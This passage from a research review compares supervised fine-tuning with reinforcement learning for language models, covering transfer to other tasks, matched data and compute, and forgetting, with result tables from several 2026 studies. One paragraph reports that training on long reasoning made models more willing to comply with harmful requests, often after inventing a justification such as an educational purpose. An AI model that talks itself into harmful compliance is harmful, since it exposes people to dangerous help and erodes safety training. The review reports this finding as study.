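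The comparison favours SFT less than it appears to. The reasoning used for SFT came from a Qwen3-8B model trained with RL on the same tasks, so SFT partly passed on what that model had learned through RL. The main comparison does not include an RL run with varied prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RL did badly in Sokoban, reaching only 43% even on puzzles like those in training, but it beat the best SFT version of that model on five cards, by 37% to 23%.

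### Longer training and equal data

Short training can also make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from the same base model as Huan and colleagues and also used solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through 20,480 mathematics solutions, transfer to other tasks was again weak or negative. When they continued for eight passes, many scores that had fallen rose above their starting values.

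| Test | Base model | SFT, long reasoning, eight passes | SFT, short human solutions, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 20.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1% | 63.3% | 38.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 52.8% |

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT on long reasoning had lowered the IFEval score from 69.2% to 42.3%. The short human solutions covered the same problems as the long ones but were of mixed quality, and they hurt transfer even with longer training. The base model also mattered, since the data that greatly improved the 14-billion-parameter model helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model only a little or made it worse.

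Training on long reasoning made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after writing themselves a justification such as an educational purpose. SFT on the same solutions without the exploratory reasoning weakened safety much less.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but results elsewhere were mixed. They do not claim that SFT is generally better, because total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward.

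Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the amount of data more closely. GRPO on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. It learned from eight answers to each problem, whereas SFT normally has one. The researchers therefore gave SFT more answers:

| SFT data | Examples | Other reasoning, compared with RL |
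|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem | About 15,000 | Worse |
| As many correct answers as in RL | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many answers as in RL, right and wrong | About 138,000 | About equal |
| The same number, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Better |

In the last two rows, the computation used to update the weights also matches RL's. This excludes the computation needed to obtain the answers, which for the best mixture includes a complete RL run.

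Answer format may again account for part of the gap in the first row. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the RL model scored 45.7 and the SFT model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1, well below what guessing would score. That test alone adds 3.7 points to the RL model's lead in the twelve-test average.

### Reward, own samples or weak baselines

Weak baselines explain most of SFT's worst failures under changed instructions, and probably much of its poor transfer from mathematics. They explain less of the difference in forgetting, because RL still preserved more of the model's earlier abilities when Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best results from many settings of each method.

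Training on the model's own samples does more to reduce forgetting than the reward does. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared training on the model's own answers with training on answers from elsewhere, each with and without wrong answers as negative examples. Models trained on their own answers forgot less, with or without the negative examples. Chen and colleagues ruled out the KL penalty as the main cause of the reduced forgetting, since removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

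How the algorithm uses the reward seems to mainly affect how much the model learns. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE, an older method that does not score answers relative to others in a group. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B gained 60.4 points with GRPO and 7.5 with REINFORCE, and neither method caused forgetting.

The reward's contribution to transfer is harder to determine. Hou and colleagues improved transfer by adding wrong answers to their SFT data, so transfer does not require every training answer to be correct. But the strongest SFT results in both that study and Lin and colleagues' study came from training on answers from RL-trained models, so a reward had already shaped the data. Testing the reward separately would require equally good answers from a model never trained with RL.

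SFT may generalise about as well as RL when a developer already has good worked solutions, especially with varied prompts and enough training. When nobody has such solutions, RL can find them if the base model sometimes succeeds at the task.
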